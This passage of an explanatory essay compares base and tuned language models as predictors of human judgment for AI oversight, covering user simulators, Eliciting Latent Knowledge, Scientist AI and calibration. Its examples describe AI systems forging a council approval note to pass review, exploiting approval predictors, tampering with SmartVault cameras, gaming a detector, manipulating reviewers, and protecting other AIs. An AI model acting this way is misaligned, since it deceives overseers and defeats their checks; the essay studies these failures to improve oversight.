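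Much of the error remained after training, however. The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an error of 0.094, about three times that of a resampled group of respondents. More training data would reduce the error only slowly. In the three models tested, a quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach an error of 0.07.

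### Learning how one person differs from another

Surveys show how groups divide, but predicting a reviewer's verdict means predicting an individual. In 2025, Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they built by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each transcript describes the task and records what the participant saw and did, so the model can use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. The loss counts only the tokens that record the participant's choices.

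In their later work on post-training, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on unseen tasks from Psych-201, a further collection of such transcripts. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. So the benefit of training on human choices carries over to new tasks, but it is modest.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format for a much wider range of material. Its more than 90 tasks come from over 40 sources and include individuals' survey answers, people's preferences between chatbot replies, poems, and draws from numerical distributions. Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by many examples in random order, all from the same person or process. The loss applies only to the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so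 it does best by spreading probability across all plausible outputs. As the examples accumulate, it does best by adjusting its forecast to the particular person or process. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model must work from the examples alone.

They use this format to measure in-context steerability, the ability to change a forecast in response to new information in the prompt. They distinguish this from using examples only to show a model which of its existing skills the task requires. Steerability matters for the council's review log because the ten earlier verdicts are there to teach the model about one reviewer's habits.

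Ordinary instruction tuning damaged this ability. Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, giving each tuned version the best of three prompt formats. Across 76 comparisons, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, which have correct answers, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Two of the seven gains came in predicting which chatbot reply a given person would prefer. For oversight, predicting how a reviewer would judge an AI system's output may be more like that task than like predicting a survey answer.

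Models trained with Spectrum Tuning usually recovered what instruction tuning had lost. The researchers trained them from the base models and tested them on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, they had lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, and were more often the best calibrated. Their accuracy was about the same in 10 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2.

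Predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey illustrate the difference. These are the figures for Qwen3 14B:

| Version of Qwen3 14B | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 4.35 | 40.6% |
| Base | 1.74 | 41.1% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.48 | 44.3% |

The instruction-tuned model picked the right answer almost as often as the base model, but was much too sure of its wrong answers. Some of Spectrum Tuning's improvement over the base model may come from how the trained model assigns probability rather than from better knowledge of people. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the training lets a model put all its probability on valid outputs, whereas a base model leaves some for other ways the document might continue. On free-text tasks, where this matters less, the trained models mostly matched the base models. This evidence supports replacing the usual tuning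 objective more strongly than it supports abandoning base models, since a plain base model came close to the best result on most tasks.

### Chiron and the model it started from

Chiron, which Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, combines several of these methods. It is trained to score people on 109 psychological traits, to predict answers withheld from a person's records, and to generate the responses of a whole group of experimental participants. Its training and test data include 288,307 personal records and about 1.4 million individual decisions. The first task uses squared error on the trait scores, and the other two use the ordinary next-token penalty on people's answers.

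The third task had a shortage of data, because published experiments usually report averages and standard deviations without the individual responses. Ye and colleagues therefore constructed virtual participants:

1. They took a pool of complete answers that other language models had given to the same experiments.
2. They chose how many copies of each answer set to include, so that the group came as close as possible to the published statistics.
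3. They edited as few answers as they could until the averages and spreads matched.
4. They adjusted the groups in each experiment together so that the differences between conditions matched too.

The resulting groups reproduced the published effects almost exactly, with an average error of 0.012 in Cohen's d. However, matching these effects does not show that the individual participants are realistic, because the way one participant's answers fit together still comes largely from language models. Chiron's training could therefore correct the spread of a group's answers while leaving unrealistic participants in the group.

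The researchers kept 15 experiments out of training for the test. Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 38 of 42 effects, compared with 33 to 35 for the other models. Its average error in effect size was 0.224 across 25 effects, against 1.254 to 3.895 for the three leading assistants. The assistants' errors were so large because their answers varied too little. Cohen's d divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of responses within them, so if simulated participants nearly all answer alike, even a tiny difference produces a very large effect size.

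Chiron did worse on one measure, a score for identifying which of 53 results were statistically significant. It correctly identified more of the null results than the other models did (14, compared with 2 to 5) but fewer of the significant ones (20, compared with 29 to 31). The scoring formula ignores correct null results, and the researchers argue that it therefore favours models that find effects everywhere. Counting both kinds of result, Chiron was right on 34 of the 53, and each of the other models was right on at most 36.

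Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of individuals' withheld answers across 29 areas, compared with 38.2% to 41.8% for the other models. Most of that advantage depended on training in the same area. On four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues left out of the prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1% and the best other model scored 37.0%.

These comparisons include what Ye and colleagues call the "unadapted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B base model", the starting point for Chiron's training. It had already been post-trained, so it is not a base model in the strict sense. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4*, the text accompanying a compressed copy, describes the weights as those of "the post-trained model". In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a discussion on Qwen's own page for the model, PhilippeEiffel quotes the developers' recommended settings for its "Instruct (or non-thinking) mode",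 a feature of a tuned assistant.

Chiron's results therefore don't directly show whether it beats a true base model. They are also weaker evidence than Ye and colleagues suppose that post-training causes narrow answers. Qwen's effect-size error, 0.798, was lower than those of the three leading assistants, and Ye and colleagues treat this as the difference between a model without post-training and models with it. But all four had been through post-training, and they also differ in size and developer.

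The comparison does show that a model already trained as an assistant could still learn to produce a realistic spread of answers. Chiron and Qwen share the same starting weights, so the fall in error from 0.798 to 0.224 measures the effect of the new training.

### Simulating the people who use chatbots

Developers who test an assistant before release often ask another assistant to play the user. Assistants play this part badly because they write complete, polite and well-organised requests. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to write the user's messages in response to the assistant's. At the start of each conversation, UserLM was given another model's summary of what the user wanted, so that testers could later give it a task. It also learned to produce a special token where the real user had ended the conversation.

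On PRISM, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36 for the untrained assistant of the same size. A commercial detector of AI-written text gave UserLM's opening messages an average score of 80% for being human, close to the 90% it gave real users' messages. Assistants playing users scored between 0 and 3%. When a chatbot said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked for help, GPT-4o stepped out of its role as the user and offered an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM.

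Starting from a base model worked better here. The finished simulator had a perplexity of 27 on PRISM when Naous and colleagues started from the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and at most 15 when they started from the base model, even without the summary of what the user wanted. Before this training, the tuned models had been ahead. The researchers suggest that assistants' training data, much of it synthetic, had moved them further from the way users write.

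It is harder to say whether UserLM measures an assistant's performance more accurately. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but a simulated user that omits a requirement will also make an assistant fail. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which UserLM conveyed on average only 64% of the details of its task, while real users conveyed 96%. These missing details may explain some of GPT-4o's lower score.

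Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to correct this. They trained a model on users' messages, as before, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward favoured conversations that conveyed all the details, ended at the right time and fooled a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns.

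They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, had no obvious defects, covered at least 80% of the task and convinced at least one of three detectors that it was human. The results varied widely:

| Source of the user's messages | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol playing a user | 6.7% |
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 13.0% |
| Best earlier simulator | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 27.8% |
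| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% |
| Real users | 80.2% |

Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 better at its task, but these totals don't show that it also made the simulator easier for a specialised detector to identify. For each simulator, the researchers trained a separate detector on that simulator's habits. The detector for UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 25% probability of being real before reinforcement learning and only 9% afterwards. Advocates of base models would expect reward training to have this effect, even when the reward is for seeming human.

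UserLM-2.0 started from a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Even before reinforcement learning, it produced twice as many valid conversations as the original UserLM, which started from a base model. This does not overturn the earlier finding, because UserLM-2.0 also used a different generation of Llama and a different selection of conversations. The direct comparison by Naous and colleagues remains better evidence on whether to start from a base model or a tuned one.

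A simulator built from a tuned model can still be useful in practice. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulators built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one prompted to play a user and the other trained on real users' messages. The researchers trained a copy of the same small assistant against each simulator and kept everything else the same. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained against the simulator built from real messages won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant. The assistant trained against the role-playing simulator won 51%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

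In automated tests, increasing the trained simulator's size from 14 to 32 billion parameters made it a better practice partner, but using larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The role-playing models apparently lacked data about how people behave, which an assistant does not automatically acquire as it becomes more capable.

### Predicting the AI system's behaviour

The same kind of training can teach a model to predict the AI system instead of the people who judge it. In July 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that works on AI oversight, proposed training a model to predict the results of experiments on the AI being overseen. The proposal's value will depend on how well such a model predicts the results of experiments that nobody has yet run.

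The council could do something similar on a small scale. It could have its letter-writing system produce several thousand letters under varied instructions, and record how often each instruction led to an offer that nobody had approved. A model trained on those records could then estimate the risk for a new instruction before the system wrote anything. The council could check that estimate just by generating more letters, whereas checking a forecast of residents' opinions would require another survey. A detailed record of how one system behaves would matter more for this task than the range of human opinion, which is the main thing a base model is supposed to preserve.

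## The case against overseeing AI with predicted human opinion

Critics question whether even a perfect forecast of human opinion would help to oversee an AI system. It would show only whether people would approve of an output, and people approve of bad outputs when they can't see what is wrong with them. Advocates of base models and advocates of purpose-trained simulators both assume that an accurate forecast would help, though they disagree about which kind of model forecasts people better.

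### A perfect forecast of a mistaken verdict

Suppose the AI system that writes the city council's letters can also file documents in the council's records. Reviewers check every offer in a letter against those records. Occasionally the system files a note saying that the council has approved a discount, which it has not, and then offers the discount in a letter. The reviewers look up the offer, find the note and approve the letter. A predictor trained on the review log forecasts their verdicts perfectly. With invented numbers, a thousand letters might divide like this:

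| Type of letter | Number | Share reviewers approve | Forecast approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 95% | 95% |
| Contains an error reviewers can see | 80 | 10% | 10% |
| Offers a discount backed by a false note | 20 | 95% | 95% |

The forecast matches the reviewers exactly, but 19 of the 20 false discounts would get through, as they would if the reviewers read every letter. A larger base model or more training data would not help. Even if the model could infer from other documents that the note was false, its training would penalize it for lowering the forecast, because the reviewers will approve.

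The problem gets worse if the AI system uses the forecasts to choose what to send. Suppose it writes 100 drafts of each letter and sends the one with the highest predicted approval. Each draft has a 1% chance of containing a false discount, and reviewers approve these drafts slightly more often than any sound one because they like discounts. The chance that at least one of the 100 drafts contains a false discount is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and a perfect predictor would always select such a draft, so 63% of the letters sent would contain a false discount. A less accurate predictor would sometimes pick a sound draft by mistake.

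### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, set out the general problem. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of cameras and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system runs it in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
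2. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted judgment.

Some sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief leave with the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The footage looks equally good in both cases, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such information.

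A possible remedy is to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using correct answers that people supply in simple cases they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator reports in human terms what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly but disagree when the footage misleads people, which is when the overseer most needs a correct answer.

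Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues think that developers who needed a billion error-free answers might get them with enough care. They worry more that, even with perfect answers, the two reporters would score equally well, so the data wouldn't favour the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the point to chatbots, noting that one that had learned to say whatever the questioner was likely to believe would also say yes when asked if it was honest.

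Better training data may not solve the problem. Someone could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage truthfully. Training on those labels would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but the reporter could instead simulate a very thorough observer who considers every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more science, but the predictor may have learned things that nobody can explain to people with reasonable effort. In each case, a reporter that simulates the best-informed human available can still miss tampering that this human would not understand.

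These arguments don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible scenario in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on much more capable systems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. For example, if two worlds produce identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator must answer the same way in both. However, a reporter could give different answers and still be wrong in both worlds. The centre was still working on the distinction when it later published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

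The SmartVault's developers want to avoid creating a human simulator by accident, but a base model that fills in the text after "Decision:" in a review log is one by design. This is harmless if the overseer treats the output as a forecast of the reviewer's verdict, but not if the overseer treats it as evidence that the letter is sound. The objection also applies to tuned assistants, since raters approve some answers by mistake.

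### Predicting what is true instead of what people write

One response is to train a predictor on something other than human opinion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, whose central model estimates whether statements are true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the programme at the nonprofit LawZero.

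People write to persuade, flatter, threaten and protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues object that an ordinary language model, pretrained to continue human text, may come to imitate the drives behind that text, including self-preservation, without its developers intending or noticing it. Preference training then adds a reward for influencing raters. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitated drives could explain why some AI agents break safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this does not further the user's goal.

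Advocates of base models see the same range of human motives as a strength, and the evidence does not yet settle how dangerous that range is. The experiments on deception and self-preservation that Bengio and colleagues cite mostly tested tuned models, so they can't show how much of the behavior comes from imitating people and how much from later training.

Imitation also reproduces human errors, so Scientist AI's developers would rewrite the training data. They would record measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so, but leave open whether it is true.

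The predictor then explains these records. Whenever someone has claimed X, a companion model called the Explainer must offer "X is true" as one explanation, and the predictor gives that statement a probability. Training favours explanations that account for many records at once. For instance, if a chemical is toxic, that one fact helps explain laboratory measurements, warning labels in several languages and a doctor's advice. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data.

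The council's false discount shows how this differs from predicting a verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the council approves 30% of proposed discounts, and that a note confirming approval exists for 90% of the approved discounts and 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the council approved the discount, given the note, is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.014), or 95%. But the discount isn't in the minutes of the meeting. If 5% of approved discounts and 98% of the others are missing from the minutes, the probability falls to 50%. A reviewer who never opens the minutes will still approve 95% of such letters. A Scientist AI predictor could report both a 95% probability that the reviewer will approve and a 50% probability that the council approved the discount, because these are separate statements. It would still be wrong about the discount if the AI system had also altered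 the minutes convincingly.

Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from a pretrained language model, so their proposal is an alternative to using base models. They say experiments that start from one could still provide evidence about the approach. Their paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments.

The human simulator could also reappear inside this design, because the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people say X". Bengio and colleagues argue that this wrong meaning would fit the measurements, translations and contradictions in the data less well than the right one. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the predictor's answers to "X is true" and "a scientist said X". They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since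 a model could hold information that it never expresses in words.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem in Bengio and colleagues addresses the narrower danger that training might accidentally produce a predictor whose errors combine to let a serious harm happen. To guard against this, the design never rewards the predictor during training for the effects its answers have after release. A guardrail also withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the log-odds of the harm by a set amount compared with giving no answer. People decide what counts as the harm.

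A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and defines two quantities:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

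According to the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* at every step of training. This holds because, within each band, the dangerous share is at most *C* times its starting value, and that starting value is at most *R*. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1, which gives no protection. The theorem assumes that *C* is finite, but the safety case also requires both *R* and *C* to be small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

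They argue that *R* should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harm occurs only if it misses 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors might well have a common cause. A single mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000.

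The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, so dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident. Ordinary pretraining has no such signal either, so part of this argument applies to base models. But the argument doesn't address the worry about human drives, because training rewards a base model for imitating them.

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior. If the data don't show a hazard and the posterior misses it, a predictor that also misses it won't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, rigged datasets, and honest mistakes caused by missing data.

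### Could a predicted committee replace a real one?

Scientist AI leaves the definition of harm to people. In a post on combining human and AI judgment, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a wider human role, claiming that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human values. A commenter named Charlie disagreed.

The commenter first argued that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them. More careful deliberation would not fix this, because people's conclusions also depend on what they have read and how others frame the arguments. Some people may regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human. The commenter preferred to learn an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency and disagreement.

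The commenter then pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system that a capable enough AI could predict. The AI could use the predicted verdict as feedback: "If the prediction is accurate, then actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary." Real meetings might even be worse, because an AI could manipulate the people in them.

In reply, Bridgers and colleagues narrowed their claim. They meant that something is a human value only if humans hold it, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions is not aligned. They had not meant that a random group of people would judge well, especially under time pressure, and they conceded that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word. As an example of better human input, they described a process in which carefully chosen people debate a series of questions and an AI drafts a constitution, or set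 of principles, from their answers. The people then criticise the draft, and the AI can challenge criticisms that seem inconsistent.

Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the committee's opinions had been predicted accurately. People would have to test the predictions. If the predictions passed, people could do less, but they would need to keep checking because values change and AI systems drift. The researchers also warned that an AI able to predict people perfectly might learn to deceive them, and might behave differently after deployment than in training.

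The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter's claim depends on accurate prediction, and the researchers accept a smaller human role once someone has demonstrated it. A real committee could provide much of that evidence with little effort. If it judged 300 randomly chosen proposals and the predictions matched every verdict, one could be 95% confident that the predictions would be wrong on fewer than 1% of similar proposals. But an AI that searches for proposals with high predicted approval will tend to find those where the prediction is too favourable, so the committee would also need to judge proposals selected by such a search.

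Even a perfect prediction would reproduce the committee's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related plan, in which an AI chooses actions by predicting how happy people will later be with the results, and note that manipulating those people might be easier than achieving good results. They suggest having people in one possible future evaluate a different one, so that manipulating the people affected by a plan can't improve its score. The evaluators would still need honest reports of what happens in the other future, so this remedy depends on solving the SmartVault problem first.

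It is also unclear how much real people add on factual questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, 2025) found that combining human and AI ratings worked better than either alone for fact-checking, but that showing raters the AI's explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) tested combining human and AI answers on a wider range of material, including science questions, long documents and conversations that might contain deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% when the researchers combined its answers with people's.

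People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model's stated confidence was too unreliable to show when it needed help. The participants were recruited through an online platform, and trained reviewers might have added more. Xu and colleagues maintain that judgments about values still need human input, but their experiment did not test this, because every task had a correct answer.

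### When the reaction is the fact

If the council wants to know whether a letter will offend residents, it needs to predict their reaction. Whether the letter offends them depends only on how they react, whereas a note in the records can be false even if none of them notices. The critics' arguments are compatible with such forecasts. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to plain facts about the world, such as where the diamond is. Bengio and colleagues would not let their predictor treat "Red is the best color" as true or false, but they would accept a statement that a particular person prefers red.

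Overseers can therefore decide how to use a forecast of human opinion by asking what would settle the question:

| Question | What settles it | What predicted opinion contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Will this letter offend residents? | Residents' reactions | A direct answer, if the forecast is accurate |
| Will the public accept the new parking charge? | The public's response | A direct answer for the stated time and conditions |
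| Would the reviewer return this letter? | The reviewer's verdict | A direct answer, useful for deciding what to review first |
| Has this resident agreed to share their data? | The resident's own decision | A guide to whom to ask, but no substitute for asking |
| Did the council approve this discount? | The council's decision | Weak evidence, and misleading if the records are false |
| Does this program have a security flaw? | Testing and inspection | Weak evidence, especially if the flaw is hard to see |
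| Is the parking charge fair? | Disputed | An estimate of how people divide, but not of who is right |

A model might correctly predict that 98% of residents would consent to sharing their data, but none of them has consented until the council asks. The forecast also doesn't identify the 2% who would not consent.

Fairness is harder to classify because people disagree about what makes a charge fair. Someone who thinks a charge is fair if the people affected would endorse it after careful thought could treat a forecast of their considered views as strong evidence, while someone who thinks a majority can be wrong about fairness would give it less weight. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to settle such questions, and say that their predictor is not guaranteed to reach moral truth.

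Many oversight decisions depend on both the facts and how people will react to them. Before sending the letter with the false discount, the council needs to know whether the discount is real and how residents will react. It should first check the offer against its own decisions and put the result in the prompt, so that the model forecasts how residents would react if they knew the discount was false. Otherwise, the forecast covers only how residents will feel until they try to claim it.

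## Whose probabilities are better calibrated

When the city council's base model gives "returned" a probability of 0.65, the number is useful only if reviewers return about 65% of the letters that get this forecast. Since 2022, base models have had a better reputation for calibration than tuned models on questions with one correct answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often they were right. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further, while replacing one option with "none of the above" made it significantly worse. Models tuned on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. At that temperature, a 99/1 split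 between two answers becomes about 86/14.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then reported that tuning had worsened GPT-4's calibration. Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from open models, whose base and tuned versions outsiders can both test.

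### Why prediction training should correct overconfidence

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for base models' good calibration. Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its top answer to some trivia questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. A simple correction would be to multiply the top answer's probability by 0.64 whenever the model is 70% confident, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The top answer would then get 60%, and the average log loss on these questions would fall by 0.023 nats. Pretraining works by lowering this loss, so a well-trained model should already have made the correction.

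The explanation must also cover answers that a model can phrase in many ways. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right. For example, on questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, it should be right about 70% of the time.

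To make "Paris" less likely in all its phrasings, a model must adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is fixed. This requires it to predict how likely it is to answer "Paris", but not whether that answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can predict its own answer from the question alone.

Their argument has three steps, and they fully prove only the first:

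1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.
2. Pretraining makes any such correction that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, although earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can foresee its own answer. The researchers prove that a small addition to the model could compute the correction from such a forecast, but not that training would find it.

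The argument also applies to instruction tuning on example responses, which uses the same loss. It doesn't apply to training on a reward for preferred or correct answers, which may or may not leave a model calibrated. Such a reward can turn a 60/40 split into 99/1, as the earlier calculation with the KL penalty showed.

### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one at school level and one mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning, with five worked examples in the prompt.

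Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly every test, whether they answered with a word or a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a noticeable difference. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, since an inaccurate model can still be calibrated if its confidence is usually low.

Many tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The problem may arise during direct preference optimization. A version of Mistral 7B that had gone through this stage was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version that had only been trained on example responses were both better calibrated. This fits the theory, because direct preference optimization is the only one of these training stages that doesn't use the prediction loss.

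Reasoning aloud made base models underconfident on mathematics. For example, 30 of a model's 50 solutions might reach the right answer while the other 20 contain various mistakes. The most common answer would be right, but the model's measured confidence in it would be only 60%. The theory predicts this kind of failure because the model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer the same kinds of problems immediately, but they lost the accuracy that reasoning can add.

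The researchers tested the condition about foresight directly. They trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, the distribution of final answers the model would give, right or wrong. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-ons predicted its answers well.

This is a reason for the council to have a base model predict the reviewer's verdict before the reasons, which is the order the council's review log already uses. If the model wrote the reasoning first, the share of continuations ending in "returned" might no longer be a reliable probability. However, the effect could be smaller here, because judging a letter may require less calculation than solving a mathematics problem.

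Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, are more optimistic about long reasoning. They sampled ten long answers to each science or mathematics question and found that agreement among a model's answers was a well-calibrated guide to whether they were correct. But they judged calibration partly by the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is underconfident. If answers with 40%, 60% and 80% agreement were right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the correlation would be perfect. They also left base models out of this experiment because those models understood the long-answer task too poorly. Their result is therefore compatible with the failure Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models.

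### Not all tuning has the same effect

Müller and colleagues also compared the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to answer letters. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept or improved on the calibration of their base models.

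DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 tended to consider several options in their reasoning, while the other two models settled on an answer early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not disclosed enough to test the idea.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that tuned versions of Qwen3 had lower calibration error than the base versions at every size tested, under all three methods of measuring confidence. The tuned versions were also better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Tuning therefore doesn't always make a model's probabilities less trustworthy.

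Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that tuning sometimes harms calibration because the narrowing produced by preference training carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model strongly favours one letter even when that answer is wrong.

### Repairing a tuned model

Xiao and colleagues further trained preference-tuned models on questions with known answers, which lowered the models' calibration error from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. The training taught the models about the subject and mainly reduced their confidence in wrong answers. More training to improve accuracy eventually worsened calibration again, so the researchers added a penalty for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

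A base model can also help correct a tuned one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small base models to adjust the confidence of larger tuned models without an answer key. Using Gemma 3 12B as the base model reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.212 to 0.070. An overseer could therefore use a tuned model to make forecasts and a base model to check its confidence.

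If both sets of weights are available, a developer can combine the models themselves. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of base and tuned models without any further training. In the simplest version, each merged weight is

(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Their main experiments used a variant that follows a curved path between the two.

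The loss of calibration they set out to repair was large. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, tuning raised Gemma 3 12B's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%. On a graduate-level science exam, the average confidence of Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

Merging recovered much of the lost calibration and sometimes produced a more accurate model than either original model. On the science exam, a Llama 3.1 8B merge with λ at 0.7 got 33.0% of questions right, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Choosing the best λ from a range overstates the method's performance, but Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report that λ = 0.5 worked well across benchmarks. Merging also weakens safety training,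 and toxicity increased as the base model's share of the merge grew.

Spectrum Tuning avoids the problem by starting from a base model and training it on varied human answers with the prediction loss. Sorensen and colleagues measured calibration on five multiple-choice tasks, including predicting a person's survey answers and which chatbot reply the person would prefer. Averaged over the five tasks, the calibration errors were:

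| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

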